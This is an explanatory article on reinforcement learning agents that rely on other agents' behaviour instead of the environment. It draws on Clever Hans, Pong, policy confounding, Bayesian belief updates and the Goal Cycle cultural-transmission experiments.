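# Reinforcement learning policies that rely on other agents' behaviour instead of the environment

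## What it means to rely on another agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more reward. When several agents share an environment, one of them can earn high reward by relying on what the others do instead of on the facts that determine the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order took the expert's place, the agent kept following it and receiving penalties, although it could observe its own past rewards.

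### Learning beside other agents

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. This sum does not depend on the reasons behind an action. In reinforcement learning, someone who finds the right office by reading the sign on the door would get the same reward as someone who finds it by following a person who has read the sign.

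An environment has a state, such as the position of every object or the cards in every hand, and each agent usually observes only part of it. Researchers call this partial observability, and they call the facts that affect the reward but that the agent can't observe its hidden state. Because a single observation may be too little to act on, designers often give agents a recurrent memory, a neural network that carries a running summary of earlier observations from one step to the next. An agent on its own can use this memory to work out what it cannot currently see. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues point out in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) that when other agents are present, the best action also depends on what they are about to do, which the agent has to predict from the same partial view.

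In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), memory greatly helped agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and training with partners of varied skill also helped. The experiments used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together, and each agent observed only its own situation. Each agent played with six unfamiliar partners in each of five kitchens. Agents with memory delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode if they had trained with partners of varied skill and 5.8 if they had trained with a single partner. A memoryless network delivered 1.08.

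*Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a university course by Herrmann and Abel (2025), defines the field as the search for optimal decision policies for two or more artificial agents in a shared environment. An agent's co-players are the other agents in that environment. In a cooperative setting, all agents work for a common return. In a competitive one, their returns usually sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed settings combine the two, as when drivers at a junction all want to avoid a crash but each would like to go first. A co-player is a partner where interests align and a rival where they conflict. Usage varies, however. For example, *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (2023) uses "co-player" only for team and mixed settings and "opponent" for zero-sum ones.

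Co-players can be people, scripted programs or other learners. In self-play, a common arrangement, they are either copies of the agent or other agents learning alongside it. The standard textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses the term both for agents that share a learning algorithm and for a policy that trains against itself. Self-play removes the need to recruit human players or write opponents by hand, but the agent only encounters the habits of its own training group.

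### Inference, proxy and convention

Learning from what others do is often sensible. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of fish that find safe food in a new place by watching where other fish gather. They also cite work on automated cars that use the behaviour of other cars to update their estimate of whether there is a pedestrian out of sight. Human drivers do something similar when a van in the next lane stops short of a crossing and they brake too, even though the van blocks their view of anyone crossing. This inference is sound because most people who stop at crossings do so for the same reason, so the van's stopping is evidence of a pedestrian no matter who is driving it. The agents that Ndousse and colleagues trained were also selective, following experts within an episode only when doing so was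 beneficial.

A commuter might never read the station names and instead get off when a certain colleague does. This works for years, until the colleague gets off at a different station for a dentist's appointment. The colleague's behaviour was a behavioural proxy, because it stood in for a fact about the task, the name of the station, with which it had happened to coincide.

In the video game Pong, a learning agent can use its opponent's paddle as a proxy for the ball, because the opponent is scripted to follow the ball up and down with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose decisions a person can read as a decision tree. The tree they examined compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked in ordinary play, where the heights of the ball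 and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996 over 100,000 frames. It may even have helped, because the ball flickers on the screen. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the scores of these agents and of ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Agents trained without the opponent in their inputs could play both versions, so the ball alone provided enough information.

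*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested a similar problem in a custom version of the game, although Delfosse and colleagues later described the problem as previously unknown. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball seemed to use the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position. The ball was on the screen in both cases, so an agent can rely on a co-player even for information it could observe directly.

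The driver and the commuter both act on P(z | b), the probability of the fact that matters, z, given the co-player's behaviour, b, and both may have estimated it correctly from experience. They differ in whether P(z | b) stays roughly the same when another co-player takes over, which depends on the co-players as much as on the policy. The driver's rule is sound among people who stop for pedestrians but becomes a proxy on a street where vans stop to unload. A policy is grounded if its actions depend on evidence about the task that stays valid when co-players change, so whether it is grounded always depends on the range of co-players considered. A grounded policy may watch other agents closely, but it needs either a reason to trust them that still holds beyond the co-players it trained with or some other evidence to check them against.

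A convention differs because it need not carry any information about the environment. Suppose two people meet in the same narrow corridor every morning, and both step to their right without having to look up. Stepping left would work as well if both did it, and the habit fails only when one of them meets a newcomer who steps the other way. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) describes the conventions of agents that trained together as efficient but arbitrary, and brittle with unfamiliar partners.

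Tessera and colleagues built a small game which shows that agents need little observation to form a convention. At each step, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' choices, and all four share a reward for accurate predictions. Each agent normally sees the previous actions of its two neighbours, but some agents were "blind" and received no observations, not even of their own past actions. The blind agents scored between 8.9 and 9.2, compared with 9.6 to 10.0 for agents that could see. Since the blind agents couldn't observe anyone's behaviour, they must have settled into fixed habits that suited one another. When the researchers replaced two of the four players with scripted ones, every type of agent scored between 4.0 and 4.8. Agents with sight and memory did hardly better than blind ones, which suggests that they too had stopped using what they saw.

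In a further experiment, agents learned from scratch alongside two scripted players that repeated a cycle of actions, starting from a random point in each episode. Because the starting point varied, no habit formed beforehand could match the players' actions. Agents with memory learned to identify the cycle and predict it.

### Clever Hans

The best-known case of a learner that relied on another's behaviour is Hans, a stallion that a Mr von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen men looked for tricks in September 1904 and found none. Hans also answered strangers while his master was away, which did much to convince the public and several scientists. The zoologist Schillings was sceptical until he questioned the horse himself and got correct answers.

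The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then settled the question with experiments, which he describes in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). He asked the horse the same kinds of question under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans heard both. They then repeated each problem with the total known.

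| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Hans did somewhat better on the calendar, naming the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates. The horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew the weekdays for those four dates.

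Pfungst next looked for the signal. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 trials in which he could not see the questioner and 89% of the 56 in which he could. The signal was a head movement that questioners made without knowing it. After asking a question, they bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but held still until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

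The jerk of the head was a behavioural proxy for the sum. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, concludes from the episode that experimenters who know the right answer should not both ask the question and score the response. The episode is also relevant to testing policies, because changing the questioner had already been tried and had misled people. Schillings, like von Osten, knew the answers and moved his head at the right moment, so the proxy still matched the answer. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because the head movements then no longer depended on it. He also failed when blinders hid the questioner from him.

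### What counts as failure

A policy fails through reliance on a co-player when its performance drops when only the co-player changes, and the rules, the rewards and the facts the policy has to discover stay the same. The failure appears only if the new co-player differs from the old one in the respect the policy depends on, as Hans's strangers show. The same applies to cross-play, in which researchers pair agents from separate training runs. A steady score with a new partner is weak evidence of a grounded policy if the new partner behaves like the old one.

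A drop in score can also mislead, because the change may have made the task harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, address this by testing agents on versions of Atari games that are simpler than the originals, or at least no harder for people. Their LazyEnemy version of Pong changes only the rival's movement, keeping its paddle still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, and a rival that stands still is no more dangerous than one that moves. An agent that tracks the ball should therefore do as well as ever, so a fall in its score suggests that it was relying on the rival's paddle. This is a cleaner test than hiding the rival, which also gives the network a kind of image that was absent from its training. Blüml and colleagues found that people improved on 13 of 15 modified games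 while the scores of deep agents mostly fell, but many of those modifications concern colours or hazards, so the totals measure brittleness in general.

Another complication in cooperative tasks is that a poor partner lowers the shared reward however well the agent adapts. This may explain part of the fall in the prediction game, since all four players share the reward and two of them were now scripted. One remedy is to compare several agents paired with the same new partners, as in the Overcooked experiment, where the partners' skill cannot explain the gap between 9.43 and 1.08 soups.

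A drop in score could mean that the policy had depended on either a proxy or a convention. Training blind agents on the same task helps distinguish the two. A blind agent cannot follow an expert or watch a paddle, so if it still scores well with the co-players it trained with, a convention is enough to succeed at that task.

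## How a co-player's policy enters what an agent learns

When an agent learns alongside a co-player, the results of its actions depend partly on what the co-player does. If the co-player's policy stays fixed throughout training, the agent can treat the co-player as part of the environment.

### The co-player as part of the environment

Suppose the environment is in state s, the learner takes action a and the co-player takes action b. The rules of the environment determine P(s′ | s, a, b), the probability that the next state is s′. The co-player's policy determines μ(b | s), the probability that it takes action b in state s. The learner controls only a, so the transition probabilities it faces are an average over everything the co-player might do:

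P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

For example, suppose two robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. The learner gets through only if it moves forward while the other robot waits. Moving forward therefore works 90% of the time if the other robot waits 90% of the time, but only 20% of the time if the other robot waits 20% of the time, even though the doorway and the rules are the same. A learner that recorded only how often it got through could not tell whether its failures were caused by the other robot or by a door that sticks.

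*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that this averaging is exact if every co-player keeps to a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. The learner then faces a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent model, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the learner's action. The optimal policy in that process is a best response to those co-players. This justifies using single-agent algorithms with fixed co-players, but the policy they find may be a poor response to other co-players.

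If a co-player has a memory, its next action depends on what it remembers as well as on the environment's state. The contents of its memory then become part of the full state, and they are hidden if the learner cannot see them. With two or more agents, the learner therefore generally needs a belief about what the others have observed, as well as a belief about the world, to predict what comes next.

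The result also fails while the co-players are still learning, because μ then changes from one episode to the next. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents each choose A, B or C and share a reward. They receive 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and 4 if both choose C. If one chooses A and the other B, they lose 20, and any other mismatch earns nothing. Early in training, when the partner still chooses at random, A earns (10 − 20 + 0)/3 = −3.33 on average, B earns −4.67 and C earns 1.33. Two agents that learn from such estimates settle on C and receive 4 instead of 10, because their low estimate of A reflected the partner's random behaviour at the time.

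A co-player's policy can affect the learner's transition probabilities even if the co-player has no effect on the learner's movements or rewards. *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and colleagues, 2017) studies this case with a learner that can see an expert. It splits the state into a part controlled by the learner's actions and a part that shows the expert, which changes according to the expert's policy. Replacing the expert leaves the task intact but changes what the learner sees, which matters if the learner has been using its view of the expert as evidence.

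### The learner's belief about the hidden state

Let z be the fact that matters, such as which of two doors hides a prize, and let h be everything the learner has observed so far. When the learner sees the co-player take action b, Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

P(z | h, b) = μ(b | z) · P(z | h) / Σ_z′ μ(b | z′) · P(z′ | h)

P(z | h) is the probability the learner gave to the hidden state z before seeing the co-player's action b. μ(b | z) is the probability that this co-player takes action b when the hidden state is z, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive this update in a more general form, with beliefs over the whole history of the game. Neural networks don't usually compute the update explicitly. Hu and Foerster rely on recurrent networks to learn an approximation.

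When a different co-player takes over, the factor μ(b | z) becomes wrong. The learner still interprets the new co-player's actions using the old co-player's probabilities. Its other evidence may be as reliable as before, but a confident misreading of the co-player's actions can outweigh it.

To interpret a co-player's action, the learner also needs to know what the co-player would have done in other circumstances. The van that stops short of a crossing is evidence of a pedestrian because μ(stop | no pedestrian) is small. Where vans often stop to unload, that probability is higher and the evidence is weaker. In the model from *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the belief after an action depends on the partner's entire policy as well as the action chosen.

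Randomness in a co-player's behaviour weakens the evidence its actions provide. Reinforcement learning agents usually take some random actions during training to discover better ones. Hu and Foerster show that when a partner acts at random with probability ε, the update leaves part of the learner's earlier belief unchanged. If ε is 1, μ(b | z) is the same for every z, so it cancels out and the learner's belief should not change at all. A learner that still updates as if the partner's actions depended on z will become confident without evidence.

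Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, point out that the exact update assumes the learner already knows its partner's policy. They compare it with a "grounded belief", which uses only what follows from the rules of the game and ignores anything a partner might have meant by an action. A grounded belief remains valid with any partner, but it leaves out information that a cooperative partner provides. Their experiments used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on hints from one another. One set of 13 policies scored an average of 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, and 6.26 when paired with one another. All 13 were trained by the same method, so most of the difference comes from what each had learned to infer from its partner's moves.

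### A worked example

An agent must choose left or right, and each is equally likely to be correct. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The agent has its own cue, which is right 80% of the time, and it sees a partner choose first. The partner is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the cue's.

The cue favours its answer by odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and the partner's choice favours its answer by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If they agree, the odds multiply to 76 to 1, so their shared answer is right 98.7% of the time. If they disagree, the odds favour the partner's answer by 19 to 4, so it is right 82.6% of the time. The agent should therefore do what the partner does in both cases, which earns 0.95 on average. Using the cue as well earns nothing extra, because it changes how confident the agent should be but never changes the best action.

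The same threshold appears in models of herding, where agents choose in turn after seeing earlier choices. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), an agent ignores its private signal once the public belief, which is based on earlier choices, is stronger than that signal. Later agents then learn nothing new from its action, and the public belief stops changing. The copying agent in the example would likewise be a poor source of evidence, because it repeats its partner's choice and ignores its own cue.

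Suppose the agent gets a different partner after training. If the new partner chooses at random, an agent that copies it will be right 50% of the time. If the new partner is an anti-expert that chooses the wrong side 95% of the time, an agent that copies it will be right only 5% of the time. The cue is still right 80% of the time in both cases. When the cue agrees with the anti-expert, an agent that still uses the old value of μ(b | z) will be 98.7% sure of an answer that is right only 17.4% of the time.

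The best policy changes if anti-experts are common enough in training. Let q be the share of episodes with an anti-expert, and let the rest have the usual expert. An agent without memory cannot tell which partner it has, so copying earns

0.95(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.95 − 0.9q

When q is 1/6, this equals the 0.8 the agent would earn from its own cue, so a memoryless agent should switch to its cue once anti-experts appear in more than one sixth of episodes. Above five sixths, it should do the opposite of whatever the partner does. Random partners do less harm and would have to appear in more than a third of episodes to make the cue the better choice. A few unreliable partners may therefore reduce the agent's reward without changing its best policy.

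An agent with memory can do better because it can work out which partner it has. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) provides the formal basis for this. If the co-player's policy comes from a known set and the learner has a prior probability for each policy in it, the game is equivalent to a single-agent problem whose hidden state consists of the environment's state, the co-player's policy and the co-player's history. In experiments with a planner based on this equivalence, the probability it assigned to the co-player's true policy generally rose during an episode.

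Suppose an episode in the example has two rounds with the same partner and a new correct answer in each. Whatever the agent chose, it can infer from the first round's reward whether the partner was right. An error is 19 times as likely from an anti-expert as from an expert. If q is 1/6, the probability that the partner is an anti-expert rises from 16.7% to 79.2% after one error and falls to about 1% after one correct choice. In the second round, the agent should therefore copy the partner if the partner was right in the first, and otherwise use its own cue. If half the partners are anti-experts, the agent should instead respond to a first-round error by choosing the opposite of the partner's second choice.

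| Share of anti-experts | Always copying | Always using the cue | Second round, after one observed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| 1/6 | 80% | 80% | 91.3% |
| 1/3 | 65% | 80% | 90.5% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 80% | 90.5% |

The cue earned the agent nothing extra beside the expert, but the agent could also use it to detect, before any reward arrives, that the expert has gone. The cue disagrees with an expert 23% of the time and with an anti-expert 77% of the time, so each disagreement multiplies the odds that the partner is an anti-expert by about 3.3.

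None of this helps an agent that trained only with experts. If it gives anti-experts a prior probability of zero and updates by Bayes' rule, it will treat every error as an expert's occasional mistake, however many it sees. A neural network does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but training only with experts does not teach it to change course after a run of errors unlike any it has seen. This may be why the sphere-visiting agent that Shah and colleagues describe kept following the wrong bot despite the penalties.

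A cue can also lose its value when the partner is no better informed. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers looking for a person who is behind one of two doors. Each has a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and neither sees the other's. They share a reward of 10 if both enter the correct door and lose 10 if both enter the wrong one. If the penalty for splitting up is 20, following their signals earns −0.4 on average, while always entering the same agreed door earns 0. If the penalty is only 2, following their signals earns 5.36. Agents may therefore ignore good evidence because the penalty for a mismatch makes doing so more rewarding.

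### When there is no reason to copy

Copying helped in the first example because the correct answer was hidden. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) argues that a fully observed, tabular learner cannot learn to copy an expert who does not affect its reward. A fully observed learner sees every relevant fact about the environment, and a tabular learner stores a separate estimate for each state and action instead of using a neural network that generalises between them.

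The agent would learn to copy the expert only if taking account of the expert earned it more reward in some states. But in a fully observed environment, each state already includes every fact that determines the reward, and the table has a separate entry for each state, so the expert's behaviour adds no useful information.

Borsa and colleagues split the state into x, the facts about the environment, and y, what the expert is doing. The learner wants Q(x, y, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in that state and acting optimally from then on. A standard way to compute Q is to set every entry to zero and repeatedly replace each one with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. At the start, no entry depends on y. The reward and the next x depend only on x and a, so no update introduces a dependence on y. The best action for a given x is therefore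 the same whatever the expert does.

The argument only rules out a benefit from watching the expert. The learner may still take the same route, since both may have found the shortest one. Borsa and colleagues likewise expected a learner with perfect information to learn the same policy whether or not it could see an expert, although a network would still have to learn to ignore the expert.

Deep reinforcement learning agents usually break both assumptions about the learner. Many observe only part of the state, so they can learn something about the rest from the expert's behaviour. They also use neural networks, which can give two different states the same internal representation. A co-player's behaviour can then help the agent tell those states apart, even if the difference was already visible. The Pong agents that tracked the opponent's paddle are a plausible example, since the ball was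 on the screen. They are not a strict test of the argument, however, because a Pong opponent does affect the score.

The remaining assumption, that the co-player has no effect on the reward, fails in most cooperative and competitive games. In those games, even a perfect table can depend on how the co-player behaves. In the doorway example, a tabular learner with full information would correctly learn to move forward if the other robot usually waits, but its table would be wrong for a robot that doesn't.

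### Policy confounding

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) explain in *Bad Habits* how a network can come to ignore a fact it needs, and they call the cause policy confounding. An agent's policy determines which situations it meets, and this can create correlations that hold only while the agent follows that policy.

The main example is a maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must then reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the correct goal, -1 for the wrong goal and -0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location, but it sees the signal only once and has to remember it. During training, it may settle into taking an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. From the second step on, it can then tell from its location which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still reach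 the right goal every time.

Suau and colleagues then tested agents in a maze with a patch of ice in the middle that pushed them from one path to the other. The agents could have taken these routes in the original maze, and the goals had not moved. But agents that relied on location went to the wrong goal.

A state representation Φ keeps some of the variables available to the agent. It is Markov if these variables are enough to predict the reward and the next representation in every state. It is minimal if the agent cannot drop any more variables without losing this property. In the maze, a minimal representation consists of the initial signal and the current location. A representation is π-Markov if its variables are enough to make these predictions in the states that the agent visits under a policy π. Under the optimal policy described above, location alone is π-Markov after the first step.

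The definition of policy confounding uses the do-operator, a notation from the study of causation. Conditioning on Φ(s) means looking at cases in which the agent's policy led to those values. Writing do(Φ(s)) means setting the variables to those values and considering every state that shares them, including states the policy never visits. A policy π confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

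R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

where R^π is the reward, or if the same kind of inequality holds for the probability of the next representation. In the maze, an agent that follows its usual policy and arrives at the green goal receives 1, because it only goes there after a green signal. If something else puts it there, the reward may be 1 or −1.

Under Theorem 1 in the paper, π confounds any π-Markov representation that uses only some of the variables in a minimal representation. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the representation's predictions would hold in every state that shares the selected values, whether or not π visits it. The smaller representation would then be Markov, but by definition nothing smaller than a minimal representation is. These smaller representations therefore depend on the policy, but experiments are needed to show whether an agent will learn one.

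Suau and colleagues compared two common algorithms in three small grid worlds, averaging results over ten training runs. PPO learns only from recent behaviour under its current policy, while DQN also learns from older experiences stored in a replay buffer. PPO's performance in the altered environments rose at first, then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN performed optimally in both the original and altered environments long after it had found the best policy, because its buffer still held experiences from other routes. In the maze, DQN maintained this performance with a buffer of 100,000 experiences, but its performance in the altered version fell when the buffer held only the latest 10,000.

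PPO continued to perform well in the icy maze when 20% of its actions were replaced with random ones during training. The same change failed in Key2Door, where the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. During training, the agent always had the key by the time it approached the door, but in the test it started near the door without the key.

In the remaining grid world, Diversion, the agent could see everything it needed. It learned to ignore the part of its observation that showed which row it was in, because its usual route never left the top row. The agent, trained with PPO, failed when a diversion forced it into the bottom row, so an agent that uses a neural network can have this problem even when it observes everything it needs. Suau and colleagues designed all three environments to expose the problem and do not establish how common it is in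 realistic ones.

Their theory concerns an agent's own policy, and applying it to co-players is an inference. The maze and the 80%/95% example both have a gap between observing and intervening. In the maze, the gap arises because the agent's own policy links its location to the signal. In the 80%/95% example, it arises because the partner's policy links the partner's choice to the correct answer. When the agent sees an expert choose left, left is correct 95% of the time, but this falls to 50% if something other than the hidden answer sets the partner's choice to left.

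These remedies are harder to apply when the agent relies on a co-player. A large replay buffer helped because it held experiences from many of the agent's own policies. If the co-player is a fixed script, every experience in the buffer involves the same co-player policy, however large the buffer is. Random actions by the learner vary its own routes, but the partner is still right 95% of the time. Replacing 20% of the partner's choices with random ones lowers that to 86%, which is still more accurate than the cue.

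The maze and the one-round example also differ in how much an agent loses by avoiding the shortcut. In the maze, an agent could remember the signal and earn just as much in training, so the shortcut is only one of several optimal policies. In the one-round example, copying is the only optimal policy, and a memoryless agent that trusted its own cue would lose 15 percentage points. An agent with memory could copy until the partner had been wrong three times in a row and lose almost nothing, because an expert is wrong that often in only about one in 8,000 sets of three rounds.

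### The advantage function

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that the advantage, which many learning algorithms use, can weaken policy confounding. Some methods strengthen an action in proportion to its Q-value, the total reward expected after taking it. The advantage is the Q-value minus the average value of the situation, so an action counts as good only if it turns out better than expected.

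Suau shows that the advantage of a state and action is 1 − p times the difference between their Q-value and the average Q-value of the alternatives. Here p is how often that state and action occur among all those that the agent represents identically. Common cases therefore have less influence on each update than rare ones do.

He illustrates this with a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key, but its representation contains only its location. Under a policy that picks the best action half the time, the agent has the key in 83.2% of its visits to the square beside the door. Moving towards the door has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and the advantages are 0.305 and −0.695. When the policy picks the best action 90% of the time, the agent almost always has the key. The Q-values stay the same, but the advantages become 0.006 and −0.994, so routine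 successes hardly affect learning any more, while a rare arrival without the key has a large effect.

In all three grid worlds, agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered environments, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. PPO's earlier failure seems to conflict with this result, since PPO normally uses advantages. Suau suggests that PPO failed because most versions of it rescale the advantages within each batch of experience, which removes their benefit. In his experiments, agents trained with this rescaling again failed in the altered environments. Larger batches improved Q-value training in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

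The evidence comes from the same three grid worlds, and Suau does not claim that advantages guarantee a sound representation. Advantages correct for an imbalance in the samples, but they don't stop an agent from copying a partner that really is the best guide available. In the 80%/95% example, when the cue and the expert disagree, copying the expert earns 0.83 on average and following the cue earns 0.17. Subtracting the same average from both doesn't change the gap, so the agent still learns to copy.

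## Following an informed partner

A partner is worth following when it knows something the agent can't see, or can find it out more easily. Ndousse and colleagues built a game, Goal Cycle, to create this situation. Their agents learned to follow experts but gradually lost the ability to play well without them.

### Goal Cycle

The game takes place on a 13 by 13 grid with obstacles and, in the basic version, three goal tiles. The tiles look identical, and their positions change every episode. An agent earns 1 for the first tile it enters and 1 for each later tile it reaches in the correct order. It loses 1.5 each time it enters a tile out of order. Nothing on the grid shows the order, so an agent has to try the tiles or watch another agent to learn it.

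An agent that keeps guessing between the two other tiles earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 per tile on average, so it does better to stop after the first one. An agent that remembers the result of its guess can do much better, because with three tiles one guess reveals the whole order. But early in training an agent hasn't learned to use that result, and the penalties discourage it from guessing at all. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, agents did not learn to rely on others.

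The experts had no privileged information. They had trained with a small penalty that gradually rose, so they had learned to find the order by trial and error with little loss of reward. They gained nothing by teaching, since each agent received only its own reward. An agent's colour changed from red towards blue as it collected rewards and went back to red after a penalty, so a learner could see who was doing well.

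### Learning without a reward

Agents that used plain PPO did no better beside experts than alone. In every training run they settled on entering one tile and stopping. Ndousse and colleagues explain this with the basic policy-gradient formula, which determines how training changes the network:

∇J = Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · R_t

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and R_t is the total reward that followed. Each gradient term is the change that would make that action more likely, and R_t scales that change.

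Suppose a learner has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and only the goal earns a reward. An expert opens the door in full view, but the learner doesn't reach the goal in that episode. Every R_t is then 0, so the sum is 0 and the network doesn't change. Q-learning has a similar problem. Once all the estimated values have fallen to zero, the estimate for the scene with the open door is also zero, and the network can output that without representing the door. The argument fits Goal Cycle less exactly, because the first tile always earns 1, but watching the expert visit the other tiles still adds nothing to the learner's return.

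The remedy was a second training task. The network also had to predict its next observation, ŝ_{t+1}, from the current observation and its own action, and training reduced the average error:

(1/T) Σ_t |s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}|

This prediction error exists whether or not the learner receives any reward. When an expert is in view, predicting the next observation requires predicting where the expert will go, so the network comes to represent the expert's behaviour. The prediction task does not reward copying, but it gives PPO information that it can use once following the expert starts to bring reward.

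In most training runs with this extra task, the agents learned to outscore the experts. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, and followed it once it had found the order. Some runs failed completely, however, and when the experts were less skilled, only one run in five produced agents that outscored them. Agents with the same prediction task but no experts still stopped after one tile.

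Without further training, the agents also followed new experts in new environments (a version with four tiles, a set of four rooms and a maze) and did better than agents that had trained alone. They did not rely on particular experts, but the expert had to be competent.

### Losing the ability to act alone

Ndousse and colleagues tracked one of the successful agents through training and tested it at intervals with no experts on the grid. At first it could solve the game by exploring on its own. After about 500,000 episodes with experts, it relied on them, and its solo score fell while its score beside them rose. When alone, it no longer tried tiles to find the order, because this avoided penalties and training no longer gave it an incentive to explore.

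To fix this, they went back to the agent as it was after about 500,000 episodes and trained it on a new schedule, with 75% of episodes solo and 25% with experts. The agent kept its solo skill, and its score beside experts stayed close to that of the agent that had continued with experts in every episode. Some of what it had learned from the experts was also useful without them. It did better alone than agents that had only trained alone, because those agents never learned to get past the first tile.

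The comparison covers a single agent, and Ndousse and colleagues did not systematically test other mixtures, so it does not show that 75% is better than other proportions. The solo episodes worked because an agent with nobody to follow had to find the order itself.

### GoalCycle3D

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, a DeepMind team moved the game into a simulated three-dimensional world. Players in GoalCycle3D cross bumpy ground, go round or jump over obstacles, and enter large coloured spheres in a cyclic order. A correct sphere gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one gives −1. After a wrong sphere, the player continues as if that sphere had been its first. Either direction round the cycle counts as correct, so with five spheres, a random order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

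The expert is a scripted bot that has the correct order from the start, whereas the Goal Cycle experts had to give up reward to learn it. The agent's inputs include a simulated laser scan of its surroundings and its reward from the previous step.

The team named the training method MEDAL-ADR, after its ingredients, and trained versions of the agent that each lacked one or more of them.

| Ingredient | What it does | Result without it |
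|---|---|---|
| Memory (M) | Carries information from one step to the next | Scores 0 |
| Expert (E) | Visits the spheres in a correct order | Scores 0 and avoids the spheres |
| Dropout (D) | Hides the expert for parts of an episode | Follows the expert but does not remember the route |
| Attention loss (AL) | Trains the network to predict where the expert is | Scores 0 and treats the expert as background |
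| Automatic domain randomisation (ADR) | Widens the range of tasks as the agent improves | Does worse in complex worlds |

The attention loss serves the same purpose as next-state prediction did in Goal Cycle. The expert's true position is only a training target, so the agent does not need it after training.

### The cultural transmission metric

The team wanted to know how much an agent gains from an expert and how much of the gain remains once the expert has gone. They ran each task three times, with the expert present throughout, present for the first half, and absent. If the agent's scores are A_full, A_half and A_solo, and the expert's own score is E, the cultural transmission metric is

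CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

An agent that ignores the expert scores about the same in all three conditions, so its CT is near 0. An agent that can only follow matches the expert's score while the expert is present and earns nothing after it leaves. Its scores are about E, 0.5E and 0, so its CT is about ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. An agent that follows and then remembers the route scores about E in both conditions with an expert and 0 without one, so its CT is about 1.

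Because the formula subtracts A_solo, an agent that does no better than the expert can reach a CT of 1 only if it scores zero alone. A CT near 0 may come from an agent that can't do the task or from one that has mastered it, so interpreting CT also requires the agent's score. The formula also has no term for a partner that is wrong, so an agent that follows every partner indiscriminately can still have a CT of 1.

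An agent might also score higher merely because another player is present, even if it learns nothing from that player. To check this, the team borrowed a design from research on animal imitation, in which a task has two equally good solutions and the demonstrator shows one. Here, the two solutions were the two directions round the cycle. An agent that worked out the order by itself would have no reason to prefer the expert's direction. Over 1,000 trials, the agent went in the expert's direction in every cycle it completed.

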